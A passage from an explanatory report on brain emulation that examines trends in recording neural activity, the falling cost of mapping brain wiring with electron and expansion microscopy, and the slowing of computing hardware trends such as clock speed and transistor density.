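A third approach would record neural activity in DNA, without wires or a microscope. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, argued that molecular biology, which might advance even faster than computer chips, could transform how neuroscientists get data from the brain. In a molecular ticker tape, an enzyme inside each neuron would copy a known strand of DNA and make more errors when the neuron was active. Researchers would later sequence the copies and infer the neuron's past activity from the errors.

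Marblestone and colleagues concluded that such a device appears to be physically possible, since every cell would store its own data, but building it would require several major advances in synthetic biology. Enzymes also work at an irregular pace, so the copies would need time stamps to show when each spike happened to roughly the nearest millisecond. Nobody had demonstrated the method in neurons by 2013. A 2025 review by Zanichelli and colleagues divided current recording methods into optical and electrical ones, so this substitution has yet to happen.

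### Denser probes

Electrodes have improved most through denser packing of recording sites. A Neuropixels probe is a thin silicon needle, or a set of them, with hundreds or thousands of sites. The sites are so close together that several detect the same spike, each at a different strength, and software uses this pattern to tell neighbouring neurons apart.

This makes spike sorting easier but uses more electrodes per neuron, while Marblestone and colleagues' lower totals depend on using fewer. In one study of neurosurgery patients, a probe read 384 channels at a time and isolated up to about 100 neurons, or nearly four channels per neuron, although the brain's movement with each heartbeat and breath reduced the yield. Norman assumes an average of one neuron per electrode, which would require 75 million electrodes for a mouse brain.

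The largest neuron counts in this field are often totals from many experiments. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, has published a Neuropixels dataset with more than 200,000 units (signals that software attributes to single neurons) from 81 mice. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a single recording of this kind captures hundreds to perhaps a few thousand at once.

### A million neurons, twice a second

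The number of neurons that calcium imaging can record has grown much faster. In 2008 it was a few thousand. By 2024, a two-photon method called light beads microscopy had recorded up to a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, at two samples per second.

A million is only about 1.3% of the neurons in the mouse brain, and the next doublings may be harder. Surgeons can replace the top of the skull with curved glass to expose the cortex, and by one estimate this window gives access to 800,000 to 1.1 million neurons. If that is right, the record already roughly matches the number of neurons in view, and further growth has to come from deeper tissue. The whole cortex has about 8.6 million neurons, 3.1 doublings from the current record, and Zanichelli and colleagues call recording all of it "at least imaginable". Going from the cortex to the whole brain would take another 3.1 doublings, and most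 of the added neurons would be in the cerebellum, which has about 52 million.

The 12-year extrapolation also leaves out how much the microscope records about each neuron. When a neuron fires, calcium flows in within about a millisecond, then takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to clear. The indicator adds a further delay, and in 2013 the usual indicators could not separate spikes in a neuron that fired more than 50 to 100 times a second. The microscope misses far more than this because it takes only two samples a second. A neuron that fires five times a second produces two or three spikes between samples, so the image shows roughly how active it has been but not when it fired. The timing matters for an emulation because the order in which two neurons fire can determine whether the connection between them strengthens or weakens.

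Zanichelli and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of samples a second, counting no more than 200 samples a second. A million neurons at two samples a second score 2 million, while a whole mouse brain at the cap would score 15 billion. That puts the target 12.9 doublings away, instead of 6.2 when only neurons are counted. They estimate that the best scores rose about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025, which is a doubling every 2.6 years. At that rate, reaching the target would take about 33 years, even if scattering and heat never slow the trend.

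### Imaging voltage directly

Some newer indicators respond to a neuron's voltage, so they can show individual spikes. They are harder to use because the change in brightness is small and lasts only milliseconds. A microscope has to collect a lot of light in that time, and the intense illumination this requires gradually destroys the indicator.

In mice, the number of neurons recorded at once with voltage imaging is growing from a low base. *Bright and photostable chemigenetic indicators for extended in vivo voltage imaging* (2019) reported spikes from dozens of neurons at once over 15 minutes. Five years later, another group recorded more than 300 neurons at 400 samples a second for over 20 minutes. Two results are too few to establish a trend, but going from 300 neurons to the whole mouse brain would take 17.9 doublings, or 36 years even at the two-year doubling time of optical imaging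 in general.

The largest voltage imaging recording so far was made in larval zebrafish, whose brains are small and almost transparent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*. Their light-sheet microscope sends a thin sheet of laser light into the brain from the side, illuminating one layer at a time for a camera. The microscope has to refocus on every layer, but its main lens is too heavy to move hundreds of times a second, so they kept the lens still and moved a mirror weighing about 0.01 g instead. With two fast cameras, they photographed each of 30 layers 200.8 times a second.

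Wang and colleagues obtained usable signals from 12,935 to 19,039 probable neurons in each of four fish, up to about a quarter of the estimated 78,000 in the brain. Some regions had no working indicator. The eyes cast a shadow over 8.6% of the imaged area, and scattering blurred another 6.7%. Moving blood cells caused flickering stripes that look like spikes, so they discarded 8% to 41% of the neurons they had identified.

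They also missed some of the spikes. Their indicator switches on and off in about half a millisecond, so the signal from a spike can start and end between two samples 5 milliseconds apart. When they recorded a single layer at 1,000 samples a second and kept only every fifth image, they lost 30% of the spikes. If the neurons they did not record were about as active as the others, they detected roughly a sixth of all the spikes in the brain.

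This problem looks solvable with a slower indicator. In simulations where the indicator's signal lasted several milliseconds, 99.7% of the spikes were still detected at the lower sampling rate. The slower indicator would also need to be as bright as the one Wang and colleagues used.

Recording duration may be harder to extend. Most recordings lasted 35 seconds, and the indicator lost half its brightness after about 210 seconds of imaging. The average laser power was about 33 times that of earlier whole-brain calcium imaging, though tests showed no significant tissue damage. The fish were awake but paralysed, because even small muscle movements corrupted the signal.

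### Why nobody has recorded a whole brain

Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain if it captures more than 90% of the neurons simultaneously. By that standard, nobody has recorded a whole brain at single-neuron resolution in any animal, even with slow calcium indicators. The closest recordings captured about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and roughly half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, typically at 1 to 30 samples a second. Wang and colleagues sampled much faster but could distinguish single neurons in only about 85% of the area they imaged, so better labelling alone would not have taken them past 90%.

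Several of these obstacles are engineering problems. For example, a second light sheet from the opposite side would reduce the blurring, and a better indicator would catch more spikes. Researchers seem likely to record more than 90% of a larval zebrafish's neurons, spike by spike, well before they do anything similar in a mouse. But success in the fish would help little in predicting when to expect it in mammals, because light-sheet microscopy requires a transparent brain.

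Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to keep whole-brain recording in mammals extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. In the human brain, they consider the trade-off between resolution and coverage fundamental and believe complete single-neuron recordings will never be possible. The neuroscientist Mark Humphries makes a similar argument in The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*. If light turned out to be the only method with enough resolution, he writes, scattering would probably obscure the signals, and heat from the light would change the activity researchers were trying to observe. Lenses that reached the deeper regions would damage many neurons on the way.

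The physical limits that Marblestone and colleagues describe apply to particular methods, so they don't establish a permanent limit on recording, and the paper lists several possible ways around them. Light sources and detectors implanted among the neurons would shorten the path through tissue. Indicators that glow by a chemical reaction would need no laser, and if they emitted infrared light, about 0.1 mW might be enough for a whole mouse brain. Imaging from outside the brain seems to face a hard plateau in mammals, well short of recording every spike. Whether recording as a whole faces one depends on these alternatives, and none of them has a track record from which to extrapolate a date.

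Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend a strategy that doesn't require recording every neuron in a large brain. Researchers would first study small animals in which they can measure both activity and wiring, and learn to predict one from the other. They would then apply what they learned to wiring maps of larger brains. Those maps come from dead tissue, which researchers can slice and image for as long as they like without worrying about heat.

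## Why did mapping the brain's wiring keep getting cheaper?

A connectome is a complete wiring map of a nervous system, showing its neurons and the synapses, or junctions, through which they signal to one another. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are only about 50 nm wide, so tracing them requires voxels of 10 to 20 nm. The eight-hour MRI scan of a living head had voxels of 0.25 mm, 25,000 times the width of a 10 nm voxel and nearly 16 trillion times the volume.

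Researchers crossed that gap by switching to dead tissue, which frees them from the limits on scan time and heat. This substitute provides only part of what a live recording would. The method destroys the tissue, so nobody can record any more activity from that brain.

### From a brain to a wiring map

To map a brain's wiring, researchers first pump chemicals that preserve the brain's structure through the animal's blood vessels as it dies. They then remove the brain, stain it with heavy metals that make cell membranes visible, and cut it into sections typically 30 to 100 nm thick. An electron microscope photographs each section. Some microscopes instead photograph the surface of an uncut block of tissue and shave off a thin layer between pictures.

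Software aligns the pictures into a three-dimensional volume and traces each neuron through it. People then proofread the result for split errors, where the software has broken one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, where it has joined two neurons into one.

Even very rare mistakes can ruin a map. At 20 nm per image, an axon 1 mm long passes through 50,000 images. If software follows it correctly from one image to the next 99.99% of the time, the chance of reaching the far end without a mistake is 0.9999^50,000, or about 0.7%.

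### How the bottleneck moved

The first connectome, published in 1986, covered the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Computers of the time could not process the images, so John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues traced every branch by hand. The project took 16 years, according to *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026).

Tracing neurons by hand was too slow to scale. In later projects it took an average of 11.2 hours per neuron. At that rate, tracing the 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain would take about 780 person-years, at 2,000 working hours a year. In the late 2010s, neural networks took over most of the tracing. The FlyWire consortium, which finished mapping a female fly's brain in 2024, spent an estimated 33 person-years on proofreading, according to *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, from the British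 research funder UKRI. That is about a twenty-fourth of the labour hand tracing would have taken.

Imaging speed was another obstacle to mapping larger brains. A mouse brain of 500 mm³ contains 5 × 10^17 voxels at 10 nm resolution, and a single electron beam scanning 40 million voxels a second would take about 400 years to image it. Manufacturers therefore built microscopes that scan with many beams at once, 61 in 2015 and 91 in later models. A 91-beam machine can average up to 200 million voxels a second after allowing for interruptions, so Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of them could image the mouse brain in about four years.

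These advances left proofreading as the bottleneck. In slides on scaling up connectomes, Stephen Plaza gave the example of a week of imaging that leads to a year of proofreading. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, contains about 120,000 neurons, and by 2025 proofreaders had finished only about 1,700 of them. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, which combined this wiring with recordings from the same animal, relied on 84 neurons whose axons people had fully proofread and 64 whose axons they had partly proofread.

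### From $16,500 to $100 per neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, including everything from preparing the tissue to proofreading. They estimate roughly $100 per neuron for recent larval zebrafish projects. The cost per neuron therefore fell 165-fold in 39 years, halving every 5.3 years on average. Total budgets hardly changed, from about $5 million for the worm to about $8 million for a larval zebrafish with 78,000 neurons.

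These figures don't form a single trend, because they come from different animals. According to Schons (2026) in *Building Brains on a Computer*, proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron, which has many more branches, can take 40 hours or more. Schons, who led the project behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report, estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. If the next point on the graph were for a mouse, the line would rise sharply.

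The zebrafish figure is also partly a forecast, because proofreading was still under way when the report appeared. Zanichelli and colleagues warn against drawing a precise trendline for reconstruction methods, since studies differ in image quality, computing power and the neurons they try to reconstruct.

Even so, the report's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects the cost falling towards about $1 per neuron by 2030. To fall from $100 to $1 in five years, the cost would have to halve every nine months, seven times as fast as the historical average. The past trend can't support that projection, which depends on software taking over most of the proofreading.

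Comparisons within one species are more useful, and they also show costs falling. Proofreading the local branches of an axon from a pyramidal neuron, one of the hardest types to trace in the mouse cortex, cost about $400 at $10 an hour. After improvements in imaging and software, the same kind of work in the mouse hippocampus became five times as efficient, which suggests it would cost about $80 in the cortex.

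### The price of a mouse brain

In 2023 the health research charity Wellcome estimated the cost of mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Schons gives Wellcome's figures for imaging and proofreading. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adds the cost of aligning the images and tracing the neurons by computer.

| Step | Estimated cost | Cost per neuron |
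|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $3–4 |
| Alignment and automated tracing | $800 million | $11 |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $100–300 |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $114–316 |

Payne says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total, but on these figures that is true only at the upper end. The share is about 86% at the lower end.

Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading a mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years, or just under three hours per neuron. A pyramidal neuron can take 40 hours, but most of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where the most common type is very small. The average is still uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues say only that proofreading could cost more than $1 billion, while at $1,000 per neuron it would cost $70 billion.

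Mapping the whole brain for less than $1 billion would mean spending less than about $14 per neuron. Imaging would leave $700–800 million. At current prices, computerised alignment and tracing would use up all of that before proofreading began, so fully automating proofreading would not be enough. Even if all the money left after imaging were available for proofreading, its cost would have to fall by 89% to 97%, to between $10 and $11 per neuron. If alignment and tracing became ten times cheaper, as Payne expects, proofreading would also have to become 10 to 34 times cheaper.

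### Automating the proofreading

The largest reported saving comes from PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google released in May 2025. It proposes many ways of joining fragments into a neuron. A second network, trained on human-verified neurons, then checks whether each resulting shape is plausible. Zanichelli and colleagues report an 84-fold increase in proofreading throughput on high-quality images.

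Januszewski and Rieger's results imply that proofreading a mouse brain would have taken about 3,600 person-years before they added artificial neuron shapes to PATHFINDER's training data. Adding millions of these shapes, which human experts could not tell from real ones, reduced errors by 4.4%. Januszewski and Rieger equate that reduction to 157 person-years of proofreading for a mouse brain. Schons's figure of 67,200 cubic micrometres proofread per hour gives almost the same total, about 3,700 person-years, though both figures may rest on the same measurements.

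This is a 28-fold reduction from Wellcome's 100,000 person-years. The 84-fold figure seems to be based on a higher estimate of the original workload, around 300,000 person-years. At the labour costs implied by Wellcome's figures, 3,600 person-years would cost about $250–750 million, or $4 to $11 per neuron. Together with cheaper tracing, that would bring the cost of the mouse map close to $1 billion, possibly well below it.

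That calculation extends results from a small piece of tissue to an entire brain, where image quality and cell types vary more. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that automated proofreading can work more widely. The team collected 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. A single model trained on them matched human accuracy in all four species, both at repairing splits and at spotting merges. It was less accurate on data unlike its training examples, but Brown and colleagues could predict where this would happen.

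Other tools save less, but they help with existing projects. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) obtained 90% of the value of guided proofreading at 80% lower cost. Their software also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, a job they estimate would have taken a person four years. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a 33.4% reduction in manual proofreading time. We can't simply multiply these savings together, because the tools fix many of the same errors.

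Verifying and labelling a fly's neurons still takes years of human effort, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*, which announced the finished map in September 2026.

### Enlarging the tissue

Expansion microscopy replaces the electron microscope with an ordinary light microscope, which cannot separate details less than about 250 nm apart. Since 2015, researchers have got around this limit by enlarging the specimen. They infuse the tissue with a gel, attach the tissue's molecules to it, and add water. The gel swells evenly in every direction and carries the molecules with it. After a twentyfold expansion, 250 nm under the microscope corresponds to 12.5 nm in the original brain.

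In measurements from 2025, a method called LICONN resolved details about 20 nm across and 50 nm in depth in mouse cortex and hippocampus, which is sharp enough to trace wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its reconstructions were about as accurate as the best from electron microscopes after the same kind of automated tracing and manual proofreading.

Speed is the main problem. LICONN imaged 0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours, so one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, compared with about 80 for a 91-beam electron microscope. Expansion also creates much more material to handle, since enlarging a 500 mm³ brain twentyfold in each direction produces four litres of gel. But LICONN used a standard, relatively inexpensive light microscope, and faster ones exist. Payne expects such microscopes to match the resolution and speed of electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost.

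### Giving each neuron a barcode

Expanded tissue can also carry coloured labels, which may make tracing easier. E11 Bio, the non-profit where Payne works, uses viruses to make each neuron produce a random combination of marker proteins that serves as a barcode. Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, give 2^18 = 262,144 possible combinations. Software can then use matching barcodes to identify two fragments as parts of one neuron, even if a damaged section separates them.

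A mouse has about 270 neurons for each of those combinations, so some neurons would share a barcode. This matters only where they lie close enough to be confused, and their positions would usually tell them apart. Getting the barcodes into the neurons is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a virus that reaches 5% to 20% of brain cells when injected into the bloodstream, and neurons without a barcode still need ordinary tracing.

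In December 2024, Payne aimed to increase both the number of barcodes and the imaged volume about tenfold each year, and to map a whole mouse brain within five years. Nine months later, Zanichelli and colleagues still described the method as unproven at scale.

Schons argues that expansion, barcodes and PATHFINDER together could produce a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. This would require nearly everything to go right. If imaging cost a tenth of Wellcome's estimate, and computerised tracing between a tenth and a hundredth, those two steps would still cost $28–110 million. Even at the low end, only about $1 per neuron would be left for proofreading. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which fits the measured results better.

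### What the wiring leaves out

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not when they fire or how strongly one affects another. Electron microscope images also contain little information about the molecules that determine firing and connection strength, such as the receptors at each synapse and the channels that control a neuron's voltage. Researchers have had the worm's wiring since 1986 but still lack the data to set these properties for all its neurons.

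Wiring can explain some behaviour. In 2024, researchers at Berkeley built a model of the fly brain from its connectome and data on which neurons excite or inhibit others. When they simulated sugar reaching its taste neurons, the model's activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. However, most of the model brain was silent during the test, and the model could not learn or fly.

Expansion microscopy can supply some of the missing molecular detail. LICONN labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and proteins that mark gap junctions, the direct electrical connections that electron microscopes often miss. Researchers have identified about 20 proteins in one piece of expanded tissue. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of different molecular labels.

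Researchers have to record activity in the living animal before they cut up its brain to map the wiring. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Any attempt to predict a larger brain's activity from its wiring will depend on paired recordings and scans like these.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the ability to map neural structure has surpassed the ability to record activity. This is already true of the worm and the fly, which have complete connectomes, though nobody has recorded all the neurons of either. For the mouse, it is still a forecast. Microscopes have recorded a million mouse neurons at once, while the largest dense wiring map contains 120,000, most of them not proofread. Current projects aim to map 10 mm³, which at the same density would hold about 1.2 million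 neurons.

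## Which computing hardware trends have stopped, and which have continued?

Computers trace the neurons in a wiring map, and they would also have to run any model built from it. Forecasts of when computers will be powerful enough usually begin with Moore's law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years. Most of those components are transistors, the electrical switches that do the computing.

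Moore's law concerns only the number of transistors, but people often use the name for several other trends that once moved with it. They have since come apart:

| Measure | Earlier pace | Break | Pace since the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | Doubled about every 2 years | Late 2010s | Doubles every 3–4 years |
| Clock speed | Doubled about every 2 years | 2004 | Rose about 60% in 20 years |
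| Energy per transistor switch | Fell by almost two-thirds each generation | Mid-2000s | Falls by about a third each generation |
| Price per transistor | Fell 20–30% a year | Early 2010s | Falls about 10% a year |
| On-chip memory per mm² | Doubled about every 3 years | About 2020 | Nearly flat |
| Capacity of a main-memory chip | Doubled every 1.5–2 years | Early 2000s | Doubles about every 4 years |
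| Operations per joule | Doubled every 1.6 years | About 2000 | Doubles every 2.6–3 years, without one-off gains |
| Operations per second per dollar | Doubled about every 1.2 years | 2000s | Doubled every 2.5 years up to 2021, and every 1.7 years since 2023 |

Only clock speed has come close to a hard plateau lasting two decades. Most of the other trends have slowed, and the one in the last row has partly recovered.

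### Why smaller transistors were faster

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes each second. For about three decades, engineers could raise it just by making transistors smaller. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) explained why this didn't have to make chips hotter. If the transistors' dimensions and voltage all shrink by the same factor, they switch faster but the chip produces the same heat per square millimetre. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

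The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) gives the calculation:

power per area = transistors per area × capacitance × clock speed × voltage²

Capacitance is the electric charge that a transistor and its wiring store per volt, and it falls in proportion to their size. Call the shrinking factor κ, which was typically 1.4 per generation. A new generation then had κ² times as many transistors per area, each with 1/κ of the capacitance. The clock ran κ times as fast, and the squared voltage fell to 1/κ² of its old value:

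κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ² = 1

Each generation therefore had twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, for the same power. The energy needed to switch a transistor once fell by a factor of κ³, or about 2.7.

Designers went further and roughly doubled the clock speed each generation, partly by dividing the processor's work into more and shorter steps. The extra speed produced heat. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) reported that power density had risen thirtyfold even though voltages had roughly followed Dennard's rule. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) puts the limit of air cooling at about 130 W per chip, and the fastest processors were close to it by the mid-2000s.

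### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate, or control terminal, passes a threshold. Some current leaks through even below the threshold, because some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get across. This leakage rises about tenfold for every 0.1 V the threshold is lowered. At room temperature, even a perfect conventional transistor would leak ten times as much for every 0.06 V, because the electrons' thermal energy doesn't fall as transistors shrink.

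Horowitz and colleagues calculated the best settings for a simple circuit from the 90 nm generation, which reached the market around 2004. With a 1 V supply, the threshold voltage that used the least energy was 0.18 V. At the best settings, leakage uses about 30% as much power as useful switching. Another step of Dennard scaling would have lowered the threshold to 0.13 V and more than tripled the leakage current.

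Engineers could have lowered the supply voltage without changing the threshold voltage, but the transistors would have switched more slowly. ACM Queue had published a warning that voltage scaling would have to slow or stop once leakage reached about half of total power.

A second kind of leakage came through the insulating layer under the gate. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that significant current escapes when this layer is less than seven atoms thick. Chip makers solved that problem in 2007 by switching to insulators such as hafnium oxide, but this didn't help with the threshold.

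The formula for power per area implies that, at a fixed voltage, a new chip generation with a 40% faster clock produces twice as much heat per square millimetre. Even at a fixed clock speed, the heat rises by 40%, because the number of transistors doubles while each one's capacitance falls only by a factor of 1.4. Chip makers gave up the faster clock and then had to find ways to leave many transistors idle.

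Keast (2006) calculated that lowering voltage from 5 V to 1 V had by itself reduced power 25-fold. He cited a projection that voltage would halve again over the next 15 years, to 0.5 V, but most processors still run at roughly 0.7 to 1 V.

### The 6,000 GHz forecast

Intel's Pentium processors went from 66 MHz in 1993 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, doubling about every 1.9 years. Suppose a forecaster in 2004 had started from a round 3 GHz and assumed a doubling every two years. The forecast for 2026, 11 doublings later, would have been

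3 GHz × 2^11 = 6,144 GHz

Intel's Core i9-14900KS, released in 2024 and one of the fastest processors ever sold, reaches 6.2 GHz in short bursts. The forecast of 6,144 GHz is about a thousand times too high. At that clock speed, light travels only 0.05 mm per cycle, so even a signal moving at the speed of light would need about 400 cycles to cross a chip 2 cm wide.

The industry made a milder version of the same mistake. In August 2001, an Intel executive said the company expected the Pentium 4's design to reach 10 GHz (Grevstad, 2001, *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4*). Three years later, Intel reportedly abandoned even a 4 GHz version (Silicon Semiconductor, 2004, *Intel stops the clock race*). Its fastest chip at the time ran at 3.6 GHz.

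The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), to which more than 800 experts contributed, set out what chips would need to achieve over the next 15 years. *ITRS MOSFET Scaling Trends, Challenges, and Key Technology Innovations* (Zeitzoff, 2005) reproduces figures from the 2003 edition, in which clock speed rises from about 3 GHz in 2003 to 53 GHz in 2018, doubling every 3.6 years. The fastest desktop processors of 2018 reached about 5 GHz.

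The roadmap's own numbers didn't fit together. Between 2003 and 2018 it had transistors per chip rising 32-fold and clock speed 18-fold, while the voltage fell from 1.2 to 0.7 V and the smallest features from 100 to 18 nm. If capacitance shrinks with feature size and the same share of transistors switches in each cycle, power rises by

32 × (18/100) × 18 × (0.7/1.2)² ≈ 35

The roadmap allowed power to double from 149 to 300 W, but it presented such figures as targets, and Zeitzoff listed power as a growing problem. The 2007 edition lowered its figure for annual clock speed growth to about 8%, which would still have given 11 GHz by 2018.

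ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) underestimated transistor density. It projected about 35 million transistors per square millimetre for mainstream processors in 2018, but Apple's A12 phone chip had 83 million that year.

### Density and cost

Transistor density has grown more slowly since then. In 2016, NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, fit 15.3 billion transistors on its 610 mm² P100 chip. Its B300, from 2025, has 208 billion on two pieces of silicon of about 800 mm² each. Density rose about fivefold in nine years, doubling every 3.8 years. This somewhat understates the density factories could achieve in 2025, because the B300 doesn't use the newest manufacturing process.

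Making transistors smaller also used to make them much cheaper. According to the ITRS, cost per function historically fell 25–30% a year, and TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* puts the decline per transistor at 20–30%. Newer processes need more steps and far more expensive machines. In 2023 Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, presented figures in which the cost per transistor had barely changed since the 28 nm generation of the early 2010s.

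The trend in prices is slightly better. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* reports that NVIDIA's GB300, which uses the B300 chip, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, after adjusting for inflation. The GB300 has 13.6 times as many transistors, so the price per transistor fell by about 10% a year. That price includes memory and NVIDIA's profit margin, which has grown, so the cost of making a transistor may have fallen faster than its price.

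### Memory

Processors keep the data they need immediately in on-chip static memory (SRAM), which stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. The area of a cell fell from about 1 µm² in 2004 to 0.027 µm² in 2018, smaller than the 0.032 µm² projected in the 2003 roadmap. It reached 0.021 µm² in 2020, in the 5 nm process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The cell did not shrink in TSMC's main 3 nm process three years later, although other circuits did.

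The limit comes largely from random differences between tiny transistors. The six transistors in a memory cell must match closely or the cell loses its bit, and matching them gets harder as they shrink. TSMC's 2 nm process brought a modest improvement, so progress in on-chip memory hasn't stopped completely. But designers who want much more memory now have to give it a larger share of the chip or stack it on top.

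Main memory uses separate chips of dynamic memory (DRAM), which store each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. As cells get narrower, the capacitor has to get taller to hold enough charge, and tall, thin capacitors are difficult to make. The 2003 roadmap already assumed that capacity would double every 2.5–3 years instead of every 1.5–2, and projected that makers would introduce 128-gigabit chips by 2016. DRAM chips in production in 2003 held 1 gigabit, and the largest announced in 2023 held 32 gigabits, so capacity had doubled every four years.

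Memory attached to AI chips has improved faster, because manufacturers began stacking DRAM chips beside the processor. This high-bandwidth memory reached NVIDIA's GPUs in 2016. GPUs (graphics processing units) perform many calculations in parallel, and most AI models run on them. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected data on 102 NVIDIA GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Memory capacity doubled every 3.3 years and bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, every 3.4 years. Computing speed with 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.4 years.

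The number of operations a GPU can perform for each byte it fetches has therefore doubled about every 2.5 years. AI models can often reuse a fetched number many times, but a program that can't will leave most of the processor idle, a problem engineers call the memory wall.

Stacked memory is also expensive. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, memory capacity per dollar of GPU grew only 9% a year and bandwidth per dollar 7.8%, so they doubled about every eight and nine years, respectively. A doubling of GPU prices would therefore cancel about eight years of growth in capacity per dollar.

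Memory prices rose steeply in 2026, when orders for AI data centres outran supply. High-bandwidth memory made the shortage worse because it takes roughly three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary DRAM. Memory prices have often soared and then collapsed when new factories opened, and this can happen again without any improvement in the technology. Forecasting from 2026 prices alone would mean treating a shortage as a trend, and forecasting from the cheapest year before it would mean treating a glut as one. The slow growth in DRAM capacity per chip, which began long before the shortage, is a better guide to the technical problem.

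### More operations per cycle

When clock speeds stopped rising, chip makers used the extra transistors to do more at once. This works because power rises with the square of the voltage as well as with clock speed. A processor core running at 80% of full speed can also run at about 80% of the voltage, so it uses

0.8 × 0.8² = 51%

of the power. Two such cores use about as much power as one at full speed, and together do 60% more work.

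Semiconductor Engineering's *A decade at the ceiling* compares a 2004 Intel Pentium 4 with a 2014 Core i7 4790K. The newer chip's base clock speed was only slightly higher, at 4 GHz, but it had four cores and 11 times as many transistors, and used 88 W instead of 115 W.

Using more cores instead of faster ones helps only if the software can divide its work. If 5% of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than 20 times as fast. According to the National Research Council, the speed of a single processor grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years, and then that growth slowed substantially. Anyone whose program needed a single fast core experienced something close to a plateau.

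AI programs fared better because most of their work consists of multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers), which a chip can do in parallel. NVIDIA's first data-centre GPU, the C870 of 2007, performed 256 operations per cycle at 1.35 GHz. The H100 of 2022 performs about 541,000 per cycle at 1.83 GHz. Its throughput is about 2,900 times as high, and the faster clock accounts for a factor of only 1.4.

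Much of this came from specialised circuits. In 2017 NVIDIA added Tensor Cores, each able to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add a third in a single cycle. That takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, while an ordinary core does one of each per cycle. Del Sozzo and colleagues credit 16-bit circuits and Tensor Cores with raising 16-bit performance roughly tenfold.

The H100's figure is also higher because its 541,000 operations use 16-bit numbers, while the C870 worked with 32-bit numbers. A circuit for shorter numbers is smaller and uses less energy, so halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. AI models still work well with the lower precision.

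Scientific programs that need 64-bit numbers have gained much less. NVIDIA's 64-bit performance peaked with the H100 and has since fallen because the company chose, for commercial reasons, to use the chip area for AI circuits. AMD's best GPU of 2025 is 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's at 64-bit arithmetic.

### Gains that can't recur

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed much faster progress than any of these trends. Huang's law, in its 2024 version, is that AI computing power per GPU rose 1,000-fold in eight years, doubling every 0.8 years. It compares the P100's 19 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers with 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers for the B200 of 2024. The gain breaks down roughly as follows:

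| Source of the gain | Factor | Can it happen again? |
|---|---|---|
| First Tensor Cores, 2017 | 6.6 | Not on this scale, unless designers find another operation to specialise in |
| From 16-bit to 4-bit numbers | 4 | Two more halvings would leave one bit |
| Skipping zeros in the data | 2 | Only for data with even more zeros |
| Two pieces of silicon in one package | 2 | Yes, but more silicon also costs more and uses more power |
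| Everything else, 2017–2024 | 10 | Yes, while manufacturing and design keep improving |

The last row shows a doubling every 2.1 years. This is close to the result in Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, which measured ordinary 16-bit performance and treated Tensor Cores and special number formats as additional improvements.

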